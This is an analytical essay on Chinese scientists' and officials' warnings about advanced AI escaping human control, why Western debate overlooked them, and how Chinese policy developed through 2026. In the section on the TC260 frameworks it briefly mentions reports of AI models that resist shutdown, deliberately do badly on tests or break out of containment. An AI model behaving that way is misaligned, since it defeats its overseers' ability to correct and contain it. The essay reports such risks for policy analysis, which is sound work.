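| January 2015 | Huang Tiejun, "super brain" article | Machines that surpass people: "angels or devils" | Summary in 2026 | Apparently none at the time |
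| July 2017 | State Council, AI plan | Effects on jobs, privacy and ethics; "robot alienation" | August 2017 | Wide, as a plan to lead the world |
| January 2018 | Zhou Zhihua, article on strong AI | Strong AI, which researchers should avoid | Brief summary in 2019 | A few specialists |
| 2018 | Zhao Tingyang, essay | Existential risk from superintelligence | 2018 | Specialists |
| October 2018 | Xi Jinping, Politburo speech | "Potential risks", unspecified | November 2018 | Specialists |
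| May 2019 | Zeng Yi and others, Beijing AI Principles | Risks of AGI and superintelligence, unspecified; an AI race | At once | Some press, often about surveillance |
| June 2021 | Liu Yuqing, Huang, Gao Wen and others, paper on AGI | Catastrophe after an intelligence explosion | Abstract at once, full text later | A few specialists |
| September 2021 | Science ministry's committee, Ethical Norms | AI outside human control | 2021 | One Hong Kong newspaper; specialists |
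| March 2023 | Zeng's group, survey from 2021 | Existential risk from strong AI | March 2023 | Specialists |
| March–May 2023 | Zeng, Huang and others, open letters | Loss of control; extinction | At once | Wide, but mostly about Western signers |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun and Zeng at the UN | Risks beyond human control; extinction | At once | Wide, especially for Zhang |
| October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | AI outside human control | Within days | Mostly about fairness between countries |
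| November 2023 | Chinese government, Bletchley Declaration | Risks of the most advanced AI | At once | Wide, as diplomacy |

Ten of the thirteen texts were available in English within a year, most of those within days or weeks, so it is only partly true that the West overlooked them. Hardly anyone abroad seems to have known about Huang's article, Zhou's article or the 2021 paper when they came out. Foreigners did read most of the others, but talked about something else in them, such as China's ambition to lead the world by 2030 or the American executives who had signed the same statement as Zeng. But when people in the West argued about whether China would ever slow down, very few cited any of these texts.

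Even that claim rests on examples, because there seems to be no count of how often Western newspapers or scholars mentioned the Chinese statements. The closest is a study of how American media wrote about AI in general. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Of these, 1,702 described AI as a competition and 480 fell under "killer robots", a category whose search terms included "existential risk" and "human control". The search was crude and will have missed some warnings phrased in other words. But if so few articles touched on losing control of AI, the number that quoted a Chinese scientist on it must have been tiny.

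### The people who did notice

In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* listed four myths about Chinese AI. The last was that there is "little to no discussion" of ethics and safety in China. Ding's main counterexample was a book from Tencent's research institute, which discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He also reported that other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such talk. Ding had published 48 issues of his *ChinAI Newsletter* by April 2019, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, and the newsletter had reached issue 361 by mid-2026.

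Ding thanked Helen Toner and Brian Tse, among others, for comments, so at least some Western and Chinese specialists in AI policy knew about this five years before the pause letter. Others heard it soon afterwards from *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream*, a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that many people worried about AI follow. The podcast listed the four myths and asked listeners how many they had heard.

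The wider press was interested in a different part of his work. His report scored China's AI capabilities at 17 on an index where the United States scored 33. GovAI, his research centre, lists coverage of the report by MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post on its page *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Fortune's July 2019 interview with him, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), opened with his view that people exaggerate China's prowess. That was a useful correction, but a reader could accept it and still think that nobody in China was worried.

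DigiChina, which began at the Washington think tank New America and later moved to Stanford, translated official texts. These included the 2017 plan, Xi's speech and, with Ding, Tan's lecture to the legislature. In June 2019 it published *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*. Its readers were mostly people who followed China for a living, and their interests varied. In *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China’s AI Development*, Costigan interviewed Ding, Danit Gal, who studied ethics and governance in East Asia, Maya Wang, who documented surveillance, and Paul Scharre, who worked on military AI. Someone could be very well informed about Chinese AI through Wang or Scharre and have no reason to read a philosopher on superintelligence.

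Georgetown University's CSET wrote for policymakers and translated Chinese documents on a larger scale. Some of its staff later made policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, WIRED traced the American chip controls of October 2022 to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding later worked. Matheny plainly knew about existential risk and had access to people who read Chinese, though nothing shows that he had read Zhao or the 2021 paper. He still helped make a policy of holding China back, which better translations would not necessarily have changed.

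Concordia AI, in Beijing, came closest to covering this subject. It published a report of about 160 pages on AI safety in China in October 2023, and it also publishes a regular newsletter. The page for *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) listed "over 1,000 subscribers" in April 2025. That is a small audience for the main English source on the topic, even if all of them were influential.

Some of this attention was also rather thin. In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (August 2019), Lucas Perry asked Ding about "the Nick Bostrom of China". Ding said he hadn't really followed up on Zhao, and that the label was mostly a headline to get people to read the newsletter. The published transcript garbles Zhao's name.

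### Language

Ding (2019) put language first in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, which looked back on his first year of ChinAI. He observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments within a day or two. Most Chinese researchers read English, while few people in the West read Chinese. Similarly, Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute said that many Chinese developers read and even co-write English papers, but very few Western developers can keep up with what their Chinese colleagues publish openly.

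Zhou's article is a good example. He ran a leading laboratory at Nanjing University and published in the magazine of China's main society for computer scientists, about as visible a place as a Chinese professor could find within his profession. Yet Ding told the Future of Life Institute that "nobody had really looked at" the article until he and his colleagues went searching. Ding had changed his mind significantly after reading more, and he suspected there was more to find. Language also explains most of why the 2021 paper got little notice. Its English abstract left out the intelligence explosion and the catastrophe, so an American who read it would have had little reason to ask for a translation.

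The imbalance has lasted. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) collects 61 articles and discussions in mainland Chinese media about four Western essays on advanced AI. A popular WeChat account summarised one of the essays, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after it appeared in January 2026. Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of that essay alone reached over a million readers. That estimate reflects views, so it isn't directly comparable with Concordia's thousand subscribers, but the difference is still striking.

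He also found that Chinese editors tended to drop passages that named China as an adversary, and only 43% of the pieces mentioned competition between the two countries. Chinese readers therefore read about Western fears of AI with much of the hostility toward China removed. During the same years, readers of English mostly heard about the rivalry and seldom about Chinese fears of AI.

The Beijing AI Principles were available in English almost at once, and they got much more coverage than the 2021 paper, so English clearly helped. But few people arguing about China in 2023 remembered them, which suggests that language was not the main obstacle.

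It also matters who decides what to translate. A group of experienced linguists translated the State Council's long plan into English within twelve days of its release, presumably because people in Washington badly wanted to know what China intended. ChinAI depended partly on tips from readers, as Ding explained in the issue that carried the *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). An anonymous contributor wrote the dispatch after attending the conference, which had 1,500 participants, including more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad. The language barrier was real, but translators could overcome it quickly when enough people cared what the Chinese texts said.

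### Ambiguous words

A reader with a good translation could still miss a warning, because the key official words have several meanings. "Controllable" can concern machines, suppliers or the state, depending on the context, and *anquan* can mean safety or security. The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or "general purpose AI", according to the translator of CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the Beijing researcher Zhu Songchun. The translator chose the second because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thought. The choice is defensible, but an English reader who searches for "AGI" won't find the article.

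Readers treated the odd phrase "robot alienation" in the 2017 plan differently. Ding told Perry that the plan could be read as already anticipating problems that arise when the goals of humans and AI don't align. Less than a year later, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) quoted the same passage as an example of China's commitment to take part in global governance, without commenting on "robot alienation". Zeng Yi was one of the paper's five authors. If he and his colleagues didn't remark on the phrase, busy officials in Washington can't be expected to have done so.

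But the clearest Chinese texts got no more Western attention than the vague ones. Zhao called superintelligence an existential risk, and the 2021 paper used the word "catastrophic", yet neither became widely known beyond specialists. The 2017 plan, which was among the vaguest about danger, became the most famous Chinese document on AI. Ambiguity explains why people could read the official texts of 2017 and 2018 without seeing a warning, though those texts may have contained little warning to begin with. It doesn't explain why so few people noticed Zhao, the 2021 paper or the signatures under a sentence that contains the word "extinction".

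### Distrust

Others understood a Chinese statement but didn't believe it. The Beijing AI Principles came out just after the United States blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and Packt Hub wondered whether the release was a signal connected with the blacklisting. It reproduced a tweet by Şerife Wong, who pointed out that computer vision was already violating human rights in Xinjiang, where China was detaining Uyghurs. She went through the promises of privacy and informed consent, found each of them broken, and ended, "So it's just for AGI?" Wong had noticed that the principles mentioned AGI, but she used it to make a joke.

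GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) contrasted at length the new talk of AI ethics in China with the use of facial recognition on the Uyghurs. Meanwhile, American politicians were becoming suspicious of any contact with Chinese researchers, which made it a bad time for an American to recommend a Beijing institute's views on superintelligence. The China Project lists several incidents from the spring of 2019. President Trump repeated a claim that Google's work directly benefited the Chinese military, and Microsoft came under attack because its researchers in Beijing had written papers with colleagues at a Chinese military university.

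The 2020 paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues is the fullest study of this distrust from the period. It grew out of a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, several of whom knew of meetings about the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. The paper traces the distrust to political tension between the United States and China, which encouraged people to describe AI as a race, and to a belief that Western and Eastern values conflict so deeply that agreement is hopeless.

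ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the second belief was mostly exaggerated, and that misunderstandings damage trust more than people suppose. Their best example is China's social credit system. Many Western reports described a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens, but scholars found a patchwork of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and corruption. They also cited the Tencent book that Ding had used against the myth about safety, a book that had received little coverage in English. They acknowledged deep disagreements, for instance over the relation between the individual and the state, but argued that countries can agree on practical rules without agreeing on the reasons. They recommended translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

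Their argument is convincing about social credit but less so about the rest. Wong did not misunderstand what was happening in Xinjiang, and a better translation would not have reassured her. The workshop's participants already wanted to cooperate, so they may have been inclined to see quarrels as misunderstandings. The paper quotes the Beijing AI Principles on privacy, dignity and fairness to show that they resemble Western ones, but it leaves out their clause on superintelligence, although Zeng had led the drafting of the principles. CNBC covered the paper, as the Cambridge research centre CSER noted, so quoting the clause might have brought it to more people than ChinAI did.

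The distrust was mutual. In October 2019 an advisory board to the Pentagon published AI principles. CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* records that few Chinese commentators wrote about them, and that most of those who did called them "false ethics" because the principles did not renounce lethal weapons that use AI. This is much the same as Wong's complaint, and in both countries readers judged the other side's principles by the worst thing its government was doing with AI.

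Distrust explains only part of this neglect, though. People who disbelieve a statement usually say why, but most Western participants in the debate left Chinese warnings out altogether instead of arguing that they were insincere. Distrust also explains the neglect of official documents better than the neglect of a lecture in Chinese to a Chinese audience, which few foreigners would ever hear about. It does account for a good part of the reaction to the Beijing AI Principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and for the response of Drexel and Kelley, who knew about the signatures of 2023 and discounted them.

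### Few speakers and little visible action

The thirteen cases involved fewer people than their number suggests. Zeng or Huang took part in six, five others came from the party or the government, and the remaining two came from Zhou and Zhao. An observer who followed Chinese AI closely in 2021 might reasonably have concluded that a handful of professors were worried and that most of their colleagues were focused on other things. The 2021 paper on AGI said much the same about Chinese academics and companies.

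There was also little visible action. Perry asked Ding in 2019 whether China had anything like the Future of Humanity Institute or the Future of Life Institute, and Ding replied, "probably not, at least not yet". He said that principles "don't have teeth" without enforcement or research funding, mentioning American companies as well as Chinese ones. In 2021 the MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati told the South China Morning Post, in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*, that the Ethical Norms were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, and that earlier there had been only high-level principles.

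The kind of speaker probably mattered as much as the number of speakers. Imbrie and colleagues looked at whom American articles mentioned when presenting AI as competition, killer robots, a gold rush or the end of work. The articles mentioned political leaders and the heads of technology companies most, and academics much less often. In the articles about competition, AI companies made up 36% of all mentions of organisations, universities 5.5% and foreign governments 1%. Chinese warnings came almost entirely from professors and officials. If the founder of Alibaba or Tencent had signed the extinction statement, reporters would surely have mentioned him.

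However, Western warnings such as the Asilomar principles and the extinction statement were not binding either, and for years only a few people in the West, such as Bostrom and Stuart Russell, argued publicly that AI might escape control. Nobody concluded from this that the West was indifferent. One serious example is also enough to refute the claim that nobody in China was worried, and by the summer of 2021 there were several. So the small number of Chinese speakers was a decent reason for specialists to be cautious in their claims before 2023. It explains much less of the lack of Western attention in October 2023, when one of the speakers was the head of the Communist Party.

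### Timing

Most of the Chinese statements came out when few people in Western politics were thinking about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2015 the American press used the theme of "killer robots" almost as often as that of competition, partly because of a campaign against autonomous weapons. By 2020 competition was far more common, with 728 uses to 96 for killer robots in a count by Imbrie and colleagues. So American reporters were losing interest in dangerous machines as the Chinese texts were becoming more explicit about them.

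Ding told Perry in 2019 that American national-security circles talked about AI as a source of economic and military power but not really about AGI. Officials who had no opinion on superintelligence had no reason to look for Chinese views on it. Reporters passed over the long-term concerns in both the Beijing guidelines and the European guidelines of 2019. Academic work on Chinese policy in these years, such as *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), covered ethics and regulation broadly, as did most academic work on Western policy.

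This seems a stronger explanation than the language barrier for the years before ChatGPT, because it covers the texts that were already in English. It is weaker from the spring of 2023, when extinction became front-page news within weeks and anyone who wanted to know whether the Chinese were worried could have gone back to Ding's translations or the Beijing AI Principles. Yet Schmidt, Sherman and Andreessen made their remarks in those same months, and in 2025 Thomas Mahnken still suspected that China had no such conversation.

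The new interest in AGI may even have made Western debate less receptive to Chinese concerns. According to Transformer, important members of the Biden administration became concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, and many in Washington came to believe that it was close and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. People who thought that way saw China as a competitor, and a Chinese scientist's fear of losing control of AGI was beside the point if the main danger was that the Chinese government would build it first.

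### A useful claim

The belief that China would never slow down also suited anyone who didn't want to slow down. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified in the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California was considering a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told residents the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer collects these and many similar cases. *US China AI Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the big technology companies, likewise names the industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the idea of a race.

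In 2017, according to a New Yorker story retold in Transformer, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, which he said had to keep up with an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Someone making that pitch would gain nothing by adding that leading Chinese scientists were afraid of AGI.

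This is evidence of a motive, and motives are easy to find. Transformer concedes that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it. It also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so Transformer has interests of its own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, first author of the 2020 paper, helped write the study the article draws on. The mistrust and usefulness explanations therefore come partly from the same person, so they support each other less than they appear to.

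Usefulness also fails to explain the behaviour of people who wanted a pause or an international treaty. They had every reason to quote Chinese scientists, because the objection they heard most was that China would never stop. Some of them already had Chinese statements to quote. Perry had discussed the Beijing AI Principles with Ding on the Future of Life Institute's own podcast, and had read out the line about avoiding a malicious AI race. Four years later the same institute published the pause letter without a Chinese version. The Center for AI Safety listed its Chinese professors without their names. No lobbyist made the two organisations do this; they were probably busy, had few Chinese contacts, and were thinking mainly about the American companies building the most powerful models.

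Not everyone who cited competition with China opposed regulation. Amodei, who has warned about losing control of AI, has argued for stricter export controls on chips so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. He doesn't treat the rivalry as a reason to leave American laboratories unregulated.

The claim's usefulness best explains the lack of notice from 2023 onwards, when laws on advanced AI became a real possibility and companies had something to lose. It explains little about why Huang's article and the 2021 paper were overlooked, since lobbyists had no reason to suppress texts that few people had read. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought Zeng Yi and Xue Lan into a public discussion of existential risk on Capitol Hill. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who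 called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

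## How much weight the statements deserved

At the end of 2023, these statements gave good reason to predict that some leading Chinese scientists would go on worrying about loss of control. It was less safe to predict that the party would take up the danger as a problem of its own, or that Chinese laboratories would face burdensome rules. The statements gave hardly any reason to expect that China would be willing to slow down together with the United States.

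### Reasons for doubt in 2023

Some of the best evidence for discounting the statements came from Concordia AI, an organisation that would have liked to find more concern. It released a long report on AI safety in China on 23 October 2023, five days after Xi announced his initiative. It dated the first worries among leading Chinese experts to 2016, a year after Huang's article, and described them as more the exception than the norm. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but the country's two main AI gatherings, BAAI's conference and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, still had no session devoted to it. Huang and Zeng were therefore not typical of their profession for most of these years.

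By the autumn of 2023, scientists were discussing the risks much more. Concordia found that at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories had posted safety research in the previous year. Companies had begun publishing ethics principles in 2018, but these were general and did not address the most advanced models. The companies remained largely passive about the risks of those models.

The government's inaction is harder to excuse, because officials already had the tools to act. They kept a registry of algorithms and required *anquan* reviews for some uses of AI. Concordia thought officials could adapt both to address the risks of the most advanced models, but found they were not doing so. China's binding rules on AI dealt mainly with content. A regulator that can require a company to test its chatbot for political errors could also require it to test whether the chatbot helps people build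 biological weapons.

In the regulators' defence, Chinese models were still behind the American ones, and few people anywhere had good tests for such capabilities, so waiting a year or two may not have seemed dangerous. But there was reason to expect them to keep waiting. Sheehan writes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which suggests that growth would take priority if it conflicted with safety.

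The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and one expert draft would have required licences for riskier uses. By the end of 2025 the legislature was still considering a comprehensive law but not treating it as urgent, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the scholars' drafts, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend work on AI that poses an existential risk. He acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars did not agree on whether the country needed a comprehensive law.

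### Reasons for belief

But officials consulted several of the worried scientists, including Gao Wen and Xue Lan. Singer, Elmgren and Guest explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. A few professors can therefore have more influence on policy in Beijing than the same number would in Washington.

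Many of them had also spoken in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no foreigners to impress. This is good evidence that they meant what they said, but it does not show that they wanted China to stop building AI. Jiang Xiaoyuan seemed sincere in Shanghai in 2017, and he still thought China had no choice but to build it.

Some of the language, such as the demand for human control, had also reached the top of the state. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control was a red line, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's review of that year. But senior leaders can give a phrase more authority without adding to its content, as Xi's initiative had already shown.

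At the end of 2023, an observer could reasonably have forecast that the party would take up the subject and give the worried scientists a bigger platform, but would avoid binding limits on advanced models while China was trying to catch up with the United States. That forecast is easier to make in hindsight, though most of the evidence for it was already public.

### The subject reaches the party

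The second of the international dialogues that began at Ditchley Park took place in Beijing in March 2024. The participants agreed on red lines for AI developers, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed their statement. No head of a Chinese AI company had signed the extinction statement ten months earlier. In May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul.

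Gao Wen seemed to be in less of a hurry than Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the World AI Conference that July, they wanted researchers to shift urgently towards safety, while Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. This did not contradict his 2021 paper, which gave no date for an intelligence explosion. But readers who took his name on it as a sign of alarm close to the leadership would have overestimated how soon he expected trouble.

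Later that month the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan had inferred from where this call appeared in the text that it concerned large-scale threats to the public. The party's own commentaries differed. An official explainer gave little sign that anything had changed since 2017, because the risks it mentioned, to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, were ones the State Council had listed that year. A follow-up article in the People's Daily called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

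In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan for the first time in twenty years and added AI *anquan* to the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Concordia AI also reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had said at Davos in January that unrestrained competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people ignore. The emergency plan is probably better evidence of concern than Ding's speech, because Chinese officials have to follow it and it does little to impress foreigners.

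### Three frameworks in three years

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, returned to long-term risks in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The internet regulator arranged the release for 9 September 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI that obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. But most of the technical measures it recommended were not aimed at these dangers, as *AI Safety in China #17* pointed out.

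The second version, in September 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. The principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to an expert commentary on the regulator's website cited in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. MIRI quotes a passage in which TC260 described a trend towards "recursive self-improvement" and questioned whether people could keep control of the technology's speed and direction. The committee also covered reports of models that resist shutdown, deliberately do badly on tests or break out of containment.

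TC260's account of the risk had changed greatly since its 2019 white paper, and the committee was now describing much the same danger as the 2021 paper on AGI. Official China had moved beyond vague talk of "controllable" AI, which someone in 2023 might have expected it never to do.

The frameworks do not bind companies, and TC260's instructions to companies were less ambitious. In the same month as the second framework, TC260 published guidelines on how AI providers should handle emergencies. These cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and their example of the most serious kind of incident is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the guidelines do not mention loss of control. A company that followed them would therefore have no procedure for a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers.

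### An institute that does not test models

Supporters of the early statements could point to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which several Chinese institutions launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who all warned about advanced AI in 2023. Its eight founding members include BAAI, Tsinghua University and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

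Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, concluded that CnAISDA's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. They also found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test advanced models, CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on such work at home, although some of its members run their own tests. Singer and colleagues thought the government supported CnAISDA mostly to gain a part in global discussions. Some officials had evidently found the worried scientists useful as envoys, whether or not the officials shared their concerns.

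Even that role may have been temporary. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization to replace CnAISDA as China's main institution for AI safety governance. China has since founded this international body in Shanghai.

Seventeen companies also signed the domestic safety pledge of December 2024, and CAICT asked them to report by March how they were carrying it out. CnAISDA issued a slightly expanded version in July 2025. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known AI company, had signed the first pledge but not the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The pledges carry no penalty, and DeepSeek's absence suggests how easily a company could step away.

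### What a Chinese company must prove

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western specialists have been too quick to see agreement in such pledges. Jack Clark of Anthropic had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville responded in July 2025 by examining the generative AI standard that China's internet regulator had issued that March.

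The standard requires a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Its list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standard, so Colville thought it was a fair guide to what the signatories had meant by "safety".

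He also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's efforts instead. The third recommended some, along with government initiatives. When he asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratisation, it denied that any such process existed. Zhipu had signed the commitments in Seoul the year before.

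Colville is right about what companies have to prove before they launch a model in China, and they spend money and legal work on meeting those requirements. An American who hears that China enforces AI *anquan* should think first of censorship. But his evidence does not show that Chinese officials mean only political control by the word. Zhipu can censor its chatbot because the law requires it and also worry about losing control of a future model. Colville also wrote before TC260's second and third frameworks, which were much more explicit.

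Part of his argument still holds. Some Western researchers regard a party that uses AI to shape what a billion people read as a catastrophic risk, and a perfectly obedient system would make the party better at this. Chinese concern about loss of control is therefore no reassurance about that risk.

CAICT gave sceptics a different kind of evidence in November 2025, when it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority and loss of control of AGI as medium to low. CAICT considered the harm from loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, and asked for long-term monitoring and preparation.

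CAICT is a founding member of CnAISDA, the body that speaks for China on the dangers of advanced AI. Its low ranking of the danger does not mean it thought the danger imaginary, but likelihood seems to have counted for a great deal. If an event has even a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is about 80 million deaths, far more than any leak of customer data could cause. To rank the leak higher, CAICT would have to think the chance tiny or expect plenty of time to deal with it later. Its work that month shows what it considered pressing. It tested 15 Chinese coding models and found that people without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of their attempts.

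### Xi's speech and the talks with Trump

Xi gave the World AI Conference's most prominent speech on the subject on 17 July 2026. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he demands that AI be "always under human control" and, near the end, calls for action to "forestall loss of control". Safety was the second of his four main points, but even there he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, presumably with American restrictions in mind. The rest of the speech was largely about growth, open-source AI and help for developing countries.

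In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She thinks the term he used (失控) probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, a meaning that "controllable" on its own never made clear. But she could not tell whether Xi was worried about machines with the wrong goals. The day before, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had given human control a wider meaning that includes preserving people's own judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that safety came earlier in the speech than it usually does in leaders' speeches, where it tends to come last.

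Two months before Xi spoke, the internet regulator and other bodies had issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. They called for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over its decisions. This is closer to a safeguard against loss of control than anything Chinese companies faced in 2023, though the guidelines would also apply to ordinary errors, such as an agent booking the wrong flight.

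More may follow. In November China's economic planning agency described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to use, and for legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. It gave no text or timetable. CNA's article on China's preparations (2026) says Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. That would explain why they write about loss of control while encouraging companies to build more capable models.

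A joint slowdown is the boldest of the predictions, and so far it has the least support. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

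Mahnken's claim that there was "no parallel conversation" is hard to reconcile with any of this, but neither leader offered to slow AI development. When Anthropic called for a slower pace that September, the Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. The Global Times had printed Zeng's defence of the open letters three years earlier.

Some American specialists expect little from such talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, rated China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. Critics also suspect that Beijing uses AI safety as cover for complaints about export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* concedes that they may be right, and notes that Foreign Ministry officials rather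 than technical experts led the Chinese side at the only round of talks under Biden, in Geneva in 2024. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by offering China an agreement that both sides could verify.

### Why later policy does not prove influence

The order of events, from Huang's article in 2015 to Xi's speech in 2026, doesn't show that the scientists persuaded the party, because other explanations also fit it.

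Progress in AI could have changed the leaders' minds without any help from the scientists. Huang, Zhao and others wrote about superintelligence for years while the leaders' language hardly changed, but within two years of ChatGPT's release, the party was calling for AI oversight. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thinks that official views evolved largely in response to the technology, and partly because groups in China raised the issue with some success. According to Lu, officials could treat the safety of Chinese models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, Lu says, a government that wants to lead abroad has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

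Foreign governments also played a part. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's creation to the months after the Bletchley summit, when Britain and the United States had founded their institutes and China had no counterpart. They give Chinese experts much of the credit for creating the group and think it may be influencing Xi. That is plausible, since many of the same people appear at every stage. But a study of an existing institution will naturally find people who worked towards it, while warnings that came to nothing leave less evidence for researchers to find.

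Shared wording is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in 2025 that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua had used car brakes to reassure readers of a Shanghai newspaper in 2023, but that is no reason to think Ding got the idea from him. "Always under human control" is a more distinctive phrase, and Xi's drafters probably took it from the science ministry's committee. Even so, they may have borrowed it only because they needed a good sentence for an international initiative.

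A specific proposal that began with the scientists and later became a rule would be better evidence. But no Chinese regulation seems to include the minimum for safety spending that Yao and Xue endorsed in 2023.

The official in Washington could have made good use of the early statements without settling who influenced whom. If scientists see where a technology is going before politicians do, their warnings can show what a government will soon discuss, even if no minister reads them. The warnings are a much poorer guide to what the government will do when safety conflicts with growth, because the scientists do not have to make that choice.
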